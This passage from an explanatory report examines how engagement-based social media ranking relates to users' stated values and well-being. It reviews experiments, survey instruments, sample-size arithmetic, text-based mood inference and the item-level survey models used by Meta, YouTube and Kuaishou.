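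They summarised the match with a rank correlation, which is 1 if the algorithm favours values in the same order as the user and −1 if it favours them in the reverse order. Posts from accounts people followed matched their values fairly well, at 0.30, but the algorithm's selection from those posts correlated negatively with their values, at −0.15. The mismatch was larger for Democrats (−0.23) than for Republicans (−0.04), and in a replication the figure for Republicans was slightly positive.

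Epstein and colleagues found that users' likes and reposts correlated with their values (0.22 to 0.41), while their replies barely did (−0.07 for Democrats and 0.06 for Republicans). People often reply to argue, and X's 2023 formula weighted predicted replies far more heavily than predicted likes, so the algorithm may have learned from users' arguments to show them more posts to argue with.

This explanation is plausible, but the study did not test it causally, as its authors acknowledge. The data on replies are also limited. Replies made up 6.8 percent of engagement events, which implies about 65 replies among the 961 labelled events from 149 people. If the explanation is correct, the problem comes less from engagement in general than from one heavily weighted kind of engagement, and a platform could reduce it without abandoning engagement ranking.

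X may already have done so. The company did not answer a request for comment, according to 404 Media's *X's Algorithm Feeds Off Ragebait and Impacts Democrats More, Study Finds* (2026), but its former head of product, Nikita Bier, responded that the finding was "no longer true". He wrote that the model predicting replies had been the largest cause of ragebait, meaning posts that provoke anger to attract reactions. He said that in July 2026 X had multiplied the reply prediction by 15 for posts by friends, so an expected quarrel with a stranger counts for relatively less. Bier claimed that this cut ragebait by an order of magnitude. The lower reply weight that X published in August 2026 is consistent with a change of policy, but his claim is the only evidence for the size of the effect. Engadget's *Study finds X algorithm prioritizes ragebait that disproportionately impacts Democrats* says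 its writer had noticed no such improvement, though one person's feed is weak evidence either way.

Epstein and colleagues' results are only indirect evidence that people dislike what X shows them, because a user who cares about tolerance may still want to read about an intolerant law. *Value Alignment of Social Media Ranking Algorithms* (2025) goes further by letting people set the weights on values themselves. In experiments with 141 and 250 participants, the resulting feeds differed substantially from the engagement-driven ones. This confirms that ranking by engagement and ranking by stated values produce different feeds, but people might still tire of the feeds they designed.

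### More use than people want

In *Digital Addiction*, Allcott, Gentzkow and Song (2021) tested whether people use their phones more than they would choose to. Between March and July 2020, they followed about 2,000 American adults who had installed an app that recorded their screen time. The study focused on Facebook, Instagram, Twitter, Snapchat, YouTube and web browsers.

The researchers randomly offered some participants the option of setting daily time limits for each app, which in most cases they could not override straight away. Nobody paid them to set limits, yet 89 percent of those with the option set ones that restricted their use. Over 12 weeks, the group with the option spent 22 fewer minutes a day (17 percent less) on the six kinds of app. On average, participants would have given up $4.26 for three weeks' access to the limits. This is hard to reconcile with the view that people's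 behaviour reveals what they want, because someone happy with their screen time would have no reason to pay to limit it.

A separate random group received $2.50 for every hour they cut from their app use over three weeks. They reduced it by 56 minutes a day. In the three weeks after the payments stopped, they still used the apps 19 minutes a day less than the control group, and in the three weeks after that, 12 minutes less. Use appears to be partly a habit, in that using an app today increases the desire to use it tomorrow.

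To estimate how much use is unwanted, Allcott and colleagues built both findings into a model. Someone planning ahead values an amount of use x at u(x), but in the moment they choose as if it were worth u(x) + γx, where γ measures temptation. Past use also adds to a "habit stock" s, which makes further use more appealing and decays over time according to sₜ₊₁ = ρ(sₜ + xₜ), with ρ between 0 and 1. Removing temptation reduces use today, which shrinks the habit stock and reduces use again tomorrow. People cut their use by 22 minutes with time limits, and in the model this reduction grows to 47.5 minutes a day in the long run. That is 31 percent of participants' original use, which is the share of social media use that the paper attributes to self-control problems.

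The 31 percent estimate depends on the model, which assumes that demand is linear and that habits decay at a constant rate. It also covers web browsers, which people use for much besides social media. The participants were volunteers in the first months of the pandemic who knew they were in an experiment. Allcott and colleagues consider their main estimate conservative, since most of the alternative assumptions they tried implied larger self-control problems. The evidence that people use these apps more than they want to is strong even if the true share differs noticeably from 31 percent.

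The control group underestimated its future use by only 6 minutes a day, or about 4 percent. This fits fairly well with Kleinberg and colleagues' assumption that users can roughly predict their own use.

The experiment did not vary how the apps ranked content, so it cannot show how much of the unwanted use comes from engagement ranking. Notifications, autoplay, boredom and messages from friends could also contribute. Twitter's internal experiments show that engagement ranking increases time spent, but not whether users regretted the extra time. It is reasonable to infer from these two kinds of evidence that engagement ranking contributes to unwanted use, but a study that changed the ranking and asked people how long they had meant to stay would test this better.

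*Essays on Economics of Media* (Beknazar-Yuzbashev, 2025) describes an experiment with a browser extension that hid posts on Facebook, Twitter and YouTube as soon as software flagged them as toxic. Users with the extension spent about a tenth less time on Facebook. They spent part of that time on other websites instead, so a platform that hides toxic posts when its competitors don't may lose users to those competitors.

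The result shows that toxic posts keep people on the service, but it does not by itself show that people stay longer than they want, since some may enjoy a fight or feel they ought to answer an insult.

### Whether well-being falls

Evidence that people see posts they dislike, or scroll for too long, does not by itself show that their well-being suffers. Milli and colleagues measured how people felt after each tweet and found that the engagement-based feed increased happiness as well as anger, sadness and anxiety. If well-being is defined most simply, as momentary feeling, these results are mixed. The audit also does not show how people felt an hour later.

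What people enjoy can also differ from what benefits them. *Tailoring recommendation algorithms to ideal preferences makes users better off* compares recommendations based on what people actually want to consume with those based on what they would ideally want. People were more likely to choose the recommendations based on their actual preferences and enjoyed them more, but felt their time was less well spent. They were also less willing to pay for the service and less inclined to use it again. An engagement ranker that learned from their choices would have picked the option they enjoyed more but valued less. If well-being means what people endorse on reflection, this result supports the claim that engagement and well-being diverge, but if it means pleasure, the result counts against that claim.

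Beknazar-Yuzbashev followed the browser experiment with a survey experiment that varied the toxicity of posts and recorded whether participants clicked to reveal them. As a proxy for welfare, participants stated how much pay they would want for transcribing 100 posts. The thesis concludes that toxicity can raise engagement while reducing welfare, but describes the welfare results as mixed. The proxy is also not a close measure of life satisfaction.

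Allcott and colleagues asked about well-being more directly and found that participants paid to cut back scored higher on an overall index of subjective well-being, mainly because they found it easier to concentrate and avoid distraction. Changes in happiness, life satisfaction, anxiety and depression were not statistically significant, but with about 2,000 participants, the experiment could easily have missed effects of 0.05 SD. The payments reduced use by 39 percent, far more than a typical ranking change would, so a new ranking that helped people only by saving them time would probably have effects on happiness too small for most studies to detect.

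A new ranking also changes what people see while they use the feed, and that could affect them separately from how much time they spend. Researchers tested this for toxic content in a 2026 experiment that measured mental health itself.

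## Measuring how users are doing

In the experiment described in *Social Media Toxicity and Mental Health* (Beknazar-Yuzbashev, Capozza and colleagues, 2026), a browser extension hid toxic posts for six weeks. The researchers measured the effect by giving participants two clinical questionnaires before and after. People who no longer saw the toxic posts ended up with worse symptoms of anxiety and depression than the control group. Clicks and ratings of single posts would not have worked, because neither shows how a person is doing after closing the app.

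Researchers and companies have several ways to measure how a person is doing. These measures differ in how much of the person's life they cover and how far back in time they go.

| Instrument | Sample wording | Scale | Period | What it misses |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Life satisfaction | "How satisfied are you with life as a whole?" | 0 to 10 | "These days" | Effects as small as most feeds can have |
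| WHO-5 | "I have felt cheerful and in good spirits" | Five statements, rescaled to 0–100 | Two weeks | Purpose, friendships, the reason for any change |
| PHQ-8, for depression | "Little interest or pleasure in doing things" | Eight symptoms, total 0–24 | Two weeks | Differences among people without symptoms |
| GAD-7, for anxiety | "Feeling nervous, anxious or on edge" | Seven symptoms, total 0–21 | Two weeks | The same |
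| Mood report by phone | "How do you feel right now?" | Often a slider | This moment | Slow effects, and moments when people ignore the phone |
| End-of-session question | "Rate your YouTube experience today" | A rating or a list of problems | One session or day | Life outside the app |
| Meta's experience surveys | "Have you ever received unwanted sexual advances on Instagram?" | Yes, in the last 7 days; yes, earlier; no | 7 days | Harm that people don't notice or don't trace to the app |
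| Neely Social Media Index | Whether something on the platform affected the person negatively | Whether it happened, then its topic and impact | 28 days | Whether the platform or its choice of users explains the result |

The WHO-5, from the World Health Organization, contains only positive statements, so it can separate people who are thriving from people who are merely all right. Clinicians use the PHQ-8 and GAD-7 to screen for illness, so both groups would score near zero on them. On both questionnaires, respondents rate how often each symptom has bothered them on a four-point scale from "not at all" to "nearly every day". The PHQ-8 is the PHQ-9 without its question about suicidal thoughts. Beknazar-Yuzbashev and colleagues left that question out for ethical reasons.

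Studies often report the share of people who score above a clinical cutoff as well as the average score. Reporting the share can make a small shift look dramatic if many people score just below the cutoff. In the toxicity experiment, average scores rose by 0.7 points for anxiety and 1.0 for depression, while the share of people with at least moderate symptoms on either scale rose by 12 percentage points.

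In experience sampling, people report their mood during the day, which largely avoids the problem of memory and lets researchers compare each person's mood with what it was an hour earlier. *The Prosocial Ranking Challenge* (Stray, Baker and colleagues, 2026) cites one such study, which linked Twitter use to lower well-being in the short term. But people may also open Twitter because they already feel low. To separate these two explanations, researchers would have to combine mood reports with a randomised change to the feed.

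End-of-session questions are more directly about the product. YouTube has asked people to tick what they had experienced on its homepage that day, with options such as too many clickbait videos and too few new topics. Cunningham and colleagues report that some platforms ask about the last session at the start of the next one. This timing misses anyone whose last session was bad enough to make them quit.

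### Reports of specific experiences

Meta has run a continuous survey on Facebook and Instagram called TRIPS ("Tracking Reach of Integrity Problems Survey"), which covers problems such as bullying, nudity, hate speech and misleading content. *Internal Instagram and Facebook Documents* (Béjar, 2023) includes the company's guide to the survey. Béjar was an engineering director at Facebook and later a consultant on well-being at Instagram. For each problem, TRIPS measures perceived reach (the share of people who say they experienced it in the last seven days), reputational reach (the share who have heard of others experiencing it) and intensity (how bad it was for those who experienced it).

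The severity of a problem can change even when the share of users who experience it does not. Cunningham and colleagues report that in 2020, Instagram compared users who had received recent product changes with a holdout group and found that the changes had made reported bullying less severe but no less common.

Instagram's researchers wanted to cover bad experiences that break no rule, so in 2021 they ran a second survey, BEEF, named after their "Bad Experiences and Encounters Framework". According to a research presentation by Instagram (2024), now a court exhibit, the survey covered 22 issues, and each respondent answered questions about five of them, chosen at random. Of the respondents, 51.6 percent said they had experienced at least one of their five issues in the past week. The share who had experienced any of the 22 must have been higher, but the 51.6 percent is not a rate of serious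 harm, because the list included problems such as too many ads and a crashing app.

In an email to Mark Zuckerberg in October 2021, Béjar argued that the company's enforcement data missed most of users' bad experiences. He wrote that only 1 percent of people with a bad experience reported it, and that Instagram took down the content in 2 percent of those cases. His 16-year-old daughter had posted about cars and received the comment "Get back to the kitchen", which upset her deeply but broke no rule.

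Such percentages can easily mislead. According to the same email, 39.4 percent of 13- to 15-year-olds had experienced negative comparison, meaning that other people's posts made them feel worse about themselves. Béjar later explained that the figure covered only teenagers who had reported some bad experience. In Instagram's presentation, 54.1 percent of that age group had reported one, so roughly 21 percent of all respondents that age had experienced negative comparison.

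Outside the companies, researchers at the University of Southern California track similar experiences across platforms with the Neely Center's *Social Media Index* (2023), which surveyed a nationally representative sample of 1,965 American adults. Its four main indicators are whether people experienced something that affected them badly, saw content they considered bad for the world, learned something useful, or felt meaningfully connected to someone. In one wave, more than one in five users of X reported a negative experience in the past 28 days, according to *How negative experiences on social media changed in the last 12 months*.

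The index's comparisons between platforms have been fairly stable. Between March 2023 and May 2024, Neely Center (2024) found more bad experiences on X, Facebook, Reddit and TikTok than on messaging services or specialised networks such as Pinterest. Motyl's *Social Media Experiences Across Nearly 2 Years*, with data up to January 2025, reported that bad experiences were mostly holding steady and good ones were increasing on some platforms.

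Respondents chose their own platforms, though, so X may look worse partly because of who uses it or what they go there to read. Dividing the sample by platform also leaves fewer respondents in each group. If 400 respondents use a service and 20 percent report a bad experience, the margin of error is about plus or minus 4 percentage points. That is precise enough to compare X with Pinterest but not to evaluate a new ranking weight.

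### How many people a study needs

The main difficulty with any of these instruments is that the effects are small. A short calculation gives the number of people needed to detect an effect.

1. Put n people in each of two groups and express their scores in standard deviations. The difference between the group averages then has a standard error (its typical chance variation) of √(2/n).
2. At the usual 5 percent level, a difference counts as statistically significant if it exceeds 1.96 standard errors.
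3. If the true effect were exactly that large, chance would push half of all experiments below the line. For 80 percent of experiments to detect it, which researchers call 80 percent power, the true effect has to be another 0.84 standard errors larger.
4. The true effect d must therefore be at least 2.8 × √(2/n). Solving for n gives n = 2 × 2.8²/d², or about 15.7/d².

| True effect | On a 0–10 scale with an SD of 2 | People needed in each group |
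|---|---|---|
| 0.15 SD | 0.30 points | about 700 |
| 0.05 SD | 0.10 points | about 6,300 |
| 0.02 SD | 0.04 points | about 39,000 |

Detecting an effect half as large takes four times as many people. Step 3 can also be used to check published results, because the smallest effect a study can reliably detect is about 2.8 times its standard error. The toxicity experiment had a standard error of 0.05 SD, so it could reliably detect effects of about 0.14 SD or more. Its estimate was 0.15 SD, with a plausible range of roughly 0.05 to 0.25. Studies near their detection limit tend to overstate effects, because overestimates are more likely to be statistically significant.

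The researchers analysed 664 people in that experiment, split roughly 60 to 40, which by the simple formula would give a standard error of about 0.08. The actual error was smaller because they compared each person's answers with that person's earlier ones, which removes most of the stable differences between people. This improved precision as much as having about two and a half times as many participants. A company that surveys users only after a change loses this advantage.

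### Why broad measures barely move

Cunningham and colleagues estimate that ranking changes usually move broad measures by less than 0.05 SD. Much of the published support for this estimate comes from experiments on political attitudes. For well-being, it depends more on what practitioners said they had seen. There is also some direct evidence, including a Facebook survey of 100,000 people that found no difference in general well-being between users who got its 2018 ranking changes and users who were held out from them for six months.

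The figure is plausible when compared with the effects of interventions designed to improve mental health. Beknazar-Yuzbashev and colleagues cite a trial in which a therapy app for distressed women improved an index of depression and anxiety by 0.29 SD, and another in which a mindfulness app improved a similar index by 0.46 SD. Giving up Facebook for four weeks improved subjective well-being by only 0.09 SD in one experiment, so it would be surprising if reordering posts did more.

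Specific experiences are easier to change than general well-being. One platform told the workshop that "a narrow scope works." It said it could reduce unwanted contact between strangers and teenagers but found it hard to raise general well-being. When Instagram hid like counts, reports of negative comparison fell by 2 percent, but general well-being did not change.

Suppose 10 percent of users are harassed in a given month, which lowers each victim's life satisfaction by 0.2 SD, and a ranking change cuts that share to 8 percent. An experiment needs about 3,200 people per group to detect this drop in harassment. But average life satisfaction rises by only 0.004 SD, because just 2 percent of users benefit, by 0.2 SD each. Detecting that rise would take almost a million people per group, so a life-satisfaction survey would almost certainly miss the effect of the change, even though the change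 is worth making.

Satisfaction with the product is only slightly easier to change than satisfaction with life, and a Facebook document described such measures as "often too noisy to give guidance in everyday product decisions". It makes sense for most teams to choose one or two specific experiences as the main outcome and keep a broad measure as a check against large harm. The broad measure is still necessary because a feed could reduce harassment but leave people lonelier.

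A null result is also not evidence that platforms have no effect on well-being, because these experiments change one person's feed while that person's friends, and the people who make the posts, still use the old system. If a new ranking changed what everyone chose to write, an experiment on individuals would not detect that effect.

### Harm that an average can hide

Suppose a new ranking harms 2 percent of users by 0.5 SD, a larger effect than either app's benefit, and doesn't affect the rest. The average falls by 0.01 SD. Detecting that change would take about 157,000 people per group. If researchers could identify the vulnerable users in advance and study only them, they would need 63 per group.

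Users' experiences differ by group. In Instagram's survey, 27.4 percent of girls aged 13 to 15 reported negative comparison in the past week, compared with 14.6 percent of boys, while more boys than girls reported being bullied (14.4 percent against 8.6 percent). These figures don't measure the effect of any ranking change, but they suggest where to look for differences in effects. Practitioners at the workshop disagreed about how much those effects vary. Those from several platforms often saw large differences by country, age or amount of use, while others thought most changes affected groups about equally.

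People with mental illness are an obvious group to study separately. *Unraveling Entangled Feeds* (Milton, Runningen and colleagues, 2026) reports on design workshops with 21 people with depression, anxiety or PTSD. Participants struggled to connect what they did on a platform with what the feed then showed them and how it made them feel. The sample is too small to show how common this is, but the findings could help researchers choose questions for a larger survey.

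Testing many subgroups produces false positives. With twenty independent tests at the 5 percent level, one will come out significant by chance on average, so researchers should name their subgroups before they see the data. Comparing groups also takes more people than most studies have. When a sample is split into equal halves, the standard error of the difference between their effects is twice that of the overall effect, so detecting a difference takes about four times as many people as detecting an overall effect of the same size. An experiment with an overall standard error of 0.05 SD can reliably detect a difference between halves only if it is 0.28 SD or more. Beknazar-Yuzbashev and colleagues estimated effects of 0.21 SD for people who mainly used Twitter and 0.01 SD for people who mainly used Reddit. That difference is worth testing in another study, but the evidence is too weak to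 justify treating the two platforms differently.

### Errors that more respondents don't fix

Many people never answer surveys, or soon stop answering them. In the Prosocial Ranking Challenge, an experiment with alternative ways of ranking feeds, Stray and colleagues received 16,823 responses to their first survey, 5,700 to the second and 3,739 to the third. The toxicity experiment enrolled 1,394 people, but fewer than half could be analysed. *What News Recommendation Research Did (But Mostly Didn't) Teach Us* (2025) reports that a news recommendation research platform with unpaid volunteer users had very low engagement with its weekly surveys, even after its developers had tried to keep them short.

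Dropout biases results most when it differs between groups. If a bad feed drives its unhappiest users out of the study, the feed will look harmless among those who remain. Checks in both experiments found no sign of this, which supports their comparisons between groups but doesn't make the remaining participants typical of all users. Question order also matters. Instagram knew the age of only 67.5 percent of its respondents because it asked for age last. People with a bad experience to report had to answer a series of follow-up questions first, so the survey may have lost more of them and understated the rates of bad experiences by age.

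Memory also introduces error, because people asked about the past week tend to include a memorable incident from the week before. TRIPS therefore offers the answer "Yes, but more than 7 days ago" for older incidents. The length of the window matters too, so a 28-day figure from the Neely index will normally exceed a 7-day figure from TRIPS even if the platforms don't differ.

Participants who guess what a study is for may give the answers they think the researchers want. Beknazar-Yuzbashev and colleagues advertised their study as a paid chance to improve one's social media experience and did not reveal what the extension did. They also hid random posts from some members of the control group, so that both groups included people with gaps in their feeds. Afterwards, people whose feeds had toxic posts hidden were no more likely than the others to report a change in their experience, which makes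 such guessing less of a concern. Studies of quitting social media can't disguise the treatment in this way, because people know when they have quit.

Mood also varies with the time of year, with exams and holidays, and with the news. A company that surveys teenagers in May, changes its feed and surveys them again in July may mistake the effect of the summer holidays for an effect of the new ranking. Surveying a control group on the same dates helps avoid this mistake. For BEEF, Instagram surveyed a holdout alongside regular users and found improvements in two issues (disturbing images and difficulty posting) and a decline in one (concern about data privacy). The toxicity experiment ran twice, once during the 2024 US election campaign and once outside it, with similar results.

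### Inferring mood from text and behaviour

Since surveys are slow and most people ignore them, platforms might prefer to infer mood from what users write and do. The evidence that text reveals mood is modest. *Fine-tuning LLMs for Passive Depression Severity Estimation from AI Mental Health Dialogue* (2026) reviews studies that compared people's writing with their depression scores. For Facebook posts and text messages, the correlations were 0.29 to 0.39, so the text accounts for at most about 15 percent of the variation in scores. For Instagram, a model given posts from one depressed and one non-depressed person identified the depressed person 63 percent of the time, compared with 50 percent for guessing.

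A model with that accuracy might catch 60 percent of depressed users and wrongly flag 40 percent of the others. If 100 users in 1,000 are depressed, it would flag 60 of them and 360 people who are not, so one flag in seven would be correct. No platform should change an individual's feed based on such flags.

Newer language models do better on some tests, though often on an easier task. Gulino and Petrucci (2026), in *Depression Risk Assessment in Social Media via Large Language Models*, asked a model to label eight emotions associated with depression in Reddit posts. It scored 0.75 on a measure of accuracy that runs from 0 to 1, and they then applied it to 469,692 comments. The model's labels mostly matched the existing ones, but this doesn't show how the writers would have answered a PHQ-8. Kim, Imieye and Yin (2025), in *Interpretable Depression Detection from Social Media Text Using LLM-Derived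 Embeddings*, found that language models without special training did well at deciding whether a text was depressive but struggled to grade severity. Experiments on feeds depend on grading severity because they look for small changes.

Weak predictions can still be useful for comparing large groups, since individual errors partly cancel out. Suppose a text score correlates at 0.39 with the questionnaire, and a ranking change improves the questionnaire score by 0.05 SD. If the change affects the text only through people's mood, the text score will improve by about 0.02 SD. Detecting that improvement will take about 41,000 people per group, compared with 6,300 using the questionnaire. A large platform can easily run an experiment of that size because it doesn't need to survey anyone to compute text scores.

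The main problem is the condition about mood. A feed with fewer insults may lead people to write fewer angry replies while they feel exactly as before, and the text score would still improve. Many users also write nothing. *Online and Survey Representations of Well-Being* (2026) argues that regional indicators built from social media posts capture how readily a self-selected group expresses well-being online, not how common well-being is in the population. Session length and other behaviour without text are no easier to interpret, as Kleinberg and colleagues' model shows.

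Inference also carries a privacy risk that surveys largely avoid. Someone who fills in a PHQ-8 knows they are disclosing something about their health and can decline. A model can produce a depression score for everyone who posts, including people who have told nobody how they feel, and that score can then leak, be used in court or guide advertising. The EU's data protection law gives health data special protection for reasons like these. A platform could reduce the risk by scoring only people who agree and keeping only group averages, but those people would again be a self-selected sample.

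## Scoring single posts for their benefit to the user

Questionnaires about mood or life satisfaction describe a person rather than a post, so a platform that wants to rank posts for well-being needs another way to score each one. The main candidates are users' answers to short questions about the post, signs that users reject it, and language models' ratings of its content.

Stray and colleagues describe how companies usually build such scores. Engineers notice a problem such as clickbait, collect examples that people have labelled, train a classifier on them, and change the ranking to show less of what it flags. Stray and colleagues object that this deals with problems one at a time, often after they have spread, and favours the problems that engineers and their friends notice. Surveys partly address this objection because users supply the labels, although the company still chooses the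 questions.

### Predicting the answer to a survey question

Five of the seven platforms at the workshop that Cunningham and colleagues reported on were already using item-level surveys. Meta has since published details of two systems. Bakhshi, Nguyen and colleagues (2025), in *Retentive Relevance*, describe one for a video feed, and Meta's *Adapting the Facebook Reels RecSys AI Model Based on User Feedback* (2026) describes another for Facebook's short videos. In outline, such a system works as follows:

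1. The platform picks video views at random and shows a one-line question. Bakhshi and colleagues ask it even if the user skipped the video.
2. Analysts weight the answers to correct for non-response. If young users answer half as often as older ones, each young user's answer counts double. This works for traits that the platform records, such as age and past activity, but not for a bad mood that makes someone dismiss the survey.
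3. They reduce the answers to yes or no. Bakhshi and colleagues count 4 and 5 on a five-point scale as yes and 1 and 2 as no. They drop the 3s, which made the predictions worse.
4. They train a small model to predict a yes. Its inputs include the main ranking model's existing predictions, such as the probability of a like, along with data about the viewer and the video.
5. The small model then produces a probability for each video under consideration, and this becomes one more input to the ranking score.

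Bakhshi and colleagues found that survey answers share little information with any single engagement signal. This is a good reason to ask the question, but it also suggests that the model in the fourth step, which is built largely from engagement predictions, will miss much of what the answers contain.

YouTube has published on this approach since 2019. *Recommending What Video to Watch Next* (Kumthekar, Nath and colleagues, 2019) describes a model that predicts several competing outcomes at once, including engagement and satisfaction. Each prediction uses its own weighted mix of small networks called experts, so predictions of watch time and of survey answers can share useful information and still differ. According to KDnuggets' *How YouTube is Recommending Your Next Video* (2019), this design did better on both time spent watching and survey responses than one in which all predictions shared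 the same layers. Because this compared two model designs, it doesn't show how much viewers gained from including survey answers in the ranking.

YouTube's engineers also had to correct for position, since people click on the first video in a list partly because it comes first. *The Ranking Effect* (Chan, Saha and colleagues, 2025), an experiment with 585 people, suggests that position affects ratings less. Moving a Reddit post from the top of the page to between sixth and tenth place cut the odds that people would choose to read it by about 40 percent, but did not detectably change how relevant, trustworthy or well made they thought it was.

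The scarcity of answers is a harder problem. In *Towards End-to-End Alignment of User Satisfaction via Questionnaire in Video Recommendation*, Li, He and colleagues (2026) report that Kuaishou, the Chinese short-video company where most of them work, asks "Are you satisfied with this video?" on about 0.5 percent of views. Users answer fewer than 2 percent of those questions. Every view leaves some record of behaviour, but a million views produce fewer than 100 answers, so when one model learns from both, the behavioural data far outweigh the answers.

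Li and colleagues therefore use a separate part of the model to predict the answers. Errors in predicting behaviour don't change this part, and errors in predicting answers don't change the rest. An extra training step compares pairs of videos that received different answers and adjusts the main model towards scoring the better-rated one higher. The step adapts direct preference optimisation, a method for training language models on human comparisons.

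Surveys can also be used to check a model that learns only from behaviour. *Uncertainty as Remedy* (2026) addresses the problem that clicks, watch time and other signals often conflict about the same video. Its model predicts a mean for the viewer's likely satisfaction and a variance for how uncertain that estimate is, and uses the uncertainty to adjust how much each training example counts. On a large short-video platform, this brought the ranking closer to questionnaire answers.

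### How accurate the predictions are

One platform told the workshop that its predictions typically correlate with users' actual answers at about 0.2, though some models do better. At 0.2, the predictions account for only 4 percent of the variation in answers.

The practical value of the predictions depends on how the platform uses them. Assume that predictions and actual ratings both follow a bell curve and have a correlation of 0.2. Of two posts chosen at random, the one with the higher prediction would get the better rating about 56 percent of the time, which is little better than chance. But a feed selects a few posts from many. If it shows only the tenth of candidates with the highest predictions, their ratings will average about 0.35 SD above those of all candidates, because the top tenth of a bell curve averages 1.75 SD above the mean and 0.2 × 1.75 = 0.35. A perfect predictor would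 gain the full 1.75 SD. Milli and colleagues' simulated feed ranked tweets by stated preference using people's actual ratings, not predictions, so a live system would probably achieve only part of the change they found.

Meta reports accuracy differently, by how often viewers agree that the Reels videos identified as matching their interests do match them. Viewers agreed for 48.3 percent of the videos identified by Meta's older rules and 63.2 percent of those identified by the survey model. Bakhshi and colleagues deal with prediction errors by acting only on the more extreme predictions. They boost a video if the predicted probability of a yes is above 0.76, a threshold at which 80 percent of boosts are correct. They demote it if the probability is below 0.38, where 60 percent of demotions are correct and the rest affect videos that the viewer would have rated well.

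Several platforms told the workshop that the same model performed differently for different users and for different subjects, such as cats and politics. A platform could collect extra answers where the model is weak, but this would interrupt those users more often.

### What the question captures

A perfect prediction is only as good as the question behind it, and the questions in use ask about quite different things.

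| Question | Company | What a high answer suggests | What it can miss |
|---|---|---|---|
| "Are you satisfied with this video?" | Kuaishou | The viewer enjoyed or approved of it | Later regret |
| "To what extent does this video match your interests?" | Meta | It suits the viewer's tastes | Whether pursuing the interest does the viewer good |
| "Was this video worth your time?" | Meta | The viewer endorses having watched it | What else the viewer could have done |
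| How likely the viewer is to come back to the app for similar posts | Meta | The viewer expects to come back | Whether the viewer wants to come back |
| "Is this kind of post good for the world?" | Facebook | The viewer thinks it benefits people in general | The viewer's own benefit |

Small changes in wording can also change the answers. Workshop participants had often found significant differences between asking whether a post makes you angry and asking whether it would make people angry. Several said it is hard to get ratings other than 4 or 5 on a five-point scale. "Worth your time" is a low bar, and when most answers bunch at the top, the model has little to learn from. YouTube has tried to spread the answers out by offering mostly superlatives, from "not good" and "good" to "extremely good" and "absolutely outstanding".

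Facebook used "worth your time" to rank political content during a 15-day test in 2020, and views of misinformation fell by 12 percent. On the "good for the world" question, posts with very high reach were less likely than average to be considered good for the world by users, and more likely to be considered bad for it.

Former employees have said that Facebook chose the survey wording "good for the world" because the answers correlated with its other measures of misinformation. Cunningham and colleagues note that a company can try out wordings until it finds an innocuous question that justifies a controversial demotion. Users still get some say in what the platform demotes, but the company can decide the outcome before it chooses the question. Publishing the rejected wordings would help outsiders tell whether it had done so.

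Meta has compared three of the questions in the table. Between December 2024 and January 2025, Bakhshi and colleagues collected about 64,000 answers on intention to return, 59,000 on interest and 76,000 on time well spent, across 18 countries. Answers about returning correlated at 0.63 with "worth your time" and at 0.58 with interest. (The confidence intervals published with these two figures don't contain them, so at least one set of numbers must be wrong.)

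The researchers then tested whether an answer about a single video helped predict if the user would come back the next day. A model that used only behaviour and background data was right 78.0 percent of the time. Adding the answer about returning raised this to 83.0 percent, while the answers about interest and time well spent made no significant difference. The question about returning is therefore the clear choice for a company that wants retention. It is a much less clear choice for well-being, because someone who can't stay away from an app and wishes they could would probably also answer "very likely". The "worth your time" question at least asks users for a judgement of value, and its failure to predict the next day's visit doesn't count against it as a measure of well-being.

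When companies rank by these predictions, answers and engagement tend to improve together. In a test on over 10 million users, Meta found 5.4 percent more high ratings, 6.8 percent fewer low ones and 5.2 percent more engagement. At Kuaishou, satisfied answers rose by 0.9 percent in one part of the service and 0.5 percent in another over seven days, and watch time rose by about half a percent in both. Bakhshi and colleagues found 2.6 percent fewer taps on "Not interested" over 14 days and 0.030 percent more sessions per user, with a margin of error of 0.026.

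These figures come from the companies themselves and support only a modest claim. Meta and Kuaishou trained their models on answers to a question and then judged them partly by answers to the same question, which shows that the models work but not that users are better off. Li and colleagues defend their question by showing that satisfied viewers also like, share and watch more than usual, but this is mixed evidence if engagement is a poor guide to well-being. Their survey appears only after seven seconds or half the video, so it misses someone who swipes away in disgust after two seconds.

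### Dislikes, hidden posts and settings

Users can also say what they don't want without waiting for a survey, for instance by hiding a post or tapping "Show less". Platforms continue to add such controls, and Facebook added a "Not Interested" button to Reels in October 2025, according to Tubefilter's *Meta’s TikTok-ification continues with a new algorithm for Facebook Reels* (2025). The effect of a tap may be brief. In an earlier version of the Reels control, "Show less" lowered a video's ranking score only temporarily, Social Media Today reported.

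These taps provide information that likes don't. Meta says that some users like a post and then ask to see fewer posts like it. Plausibly, some of these likes are a courtesy, because the friend who posted can see a like but nobody else sees a request for less.

Few people use such controls, so a healthy setting that is off by default does little for most users. A 2022 analysis at Facebook found that users gave negative reactions about 0.5 percent as often as positive ones. Making a control easier to find can help, and one platform told the workshop that this had raised participation as much as tenfold, but defaults matter more. Only 0.72 percent of people hid like counts when Meta gave them the option, while 35 percent left them hidden when that was the default.

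Rare signals can improve everyone's feed if a model learns to predict them. Facebook trained a model on light negative feedback, such as taps on the X in the corner of a post, and used its predicted probability of a dislike to help rank posts. Compared with a control group, survey answers on whether posts were worth people's time improved by 3.3 percent, and answers on whether they led to useful political discussions improved by 4.3 percent. The prevalence of what Facebook called viral inflammatory content fell by 8 to 10 percent. This is better evidence than Meta's and Kuaishou's gains on the same questions they used for training, because Facebook judged the model by measures it wasn't trained on. However, the results come from leaked documents, and outsiders haven't replicated them.

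Negative feedback is also easy to abuse. Some Twitter users reported or hid posts to harm opponents and promote their own causes, so a platform that acts on all negative feedback lets organised groups suppress others. Platforms respond by capping the influence of any one user or by giving more weight to users whose past reports proved reliable. Facebook also found that an account is more likely to post low-quality material if the people who react negatively to it are diverse.

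As a measure of well-being, negative feedback mainly captures annoyance and distress that people recognise at the time. It will help someone who keeps seeing insults or photographs of an ex-partner. It does much less for someone who stays up until two in the morning watching clips they enjoy, because they have no reason to give negative feedback. It can also hide posts that people would rather not see but need to, such as flood warnings.

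### Language models that read for values

Surveys and taps depend on users' reactions, but a language model can rate a new post before anyone has reacted to it. It can also rate posts for qualities that no button records.

*Value Alignment of Social Media Ranking Algorithms* describes a detailed version for X. OpenAI's GPT-4o rates each post from 0 to 6 on the 19 basic values that Epstein and colleagues used. The user gives each value a weight between −1 and 1, and the post's score is the sum of each rating times its value's weight. Suppose someone sets caring to 1, wealth to −0.5 and the rest to 0. A post about a neighbour's charity appeal that rates 5 for caring and 2 for wealth scores 5 − 1 = 4. A post boasting about a new car that rates 0 for caring and 6 for wealth scores −3.

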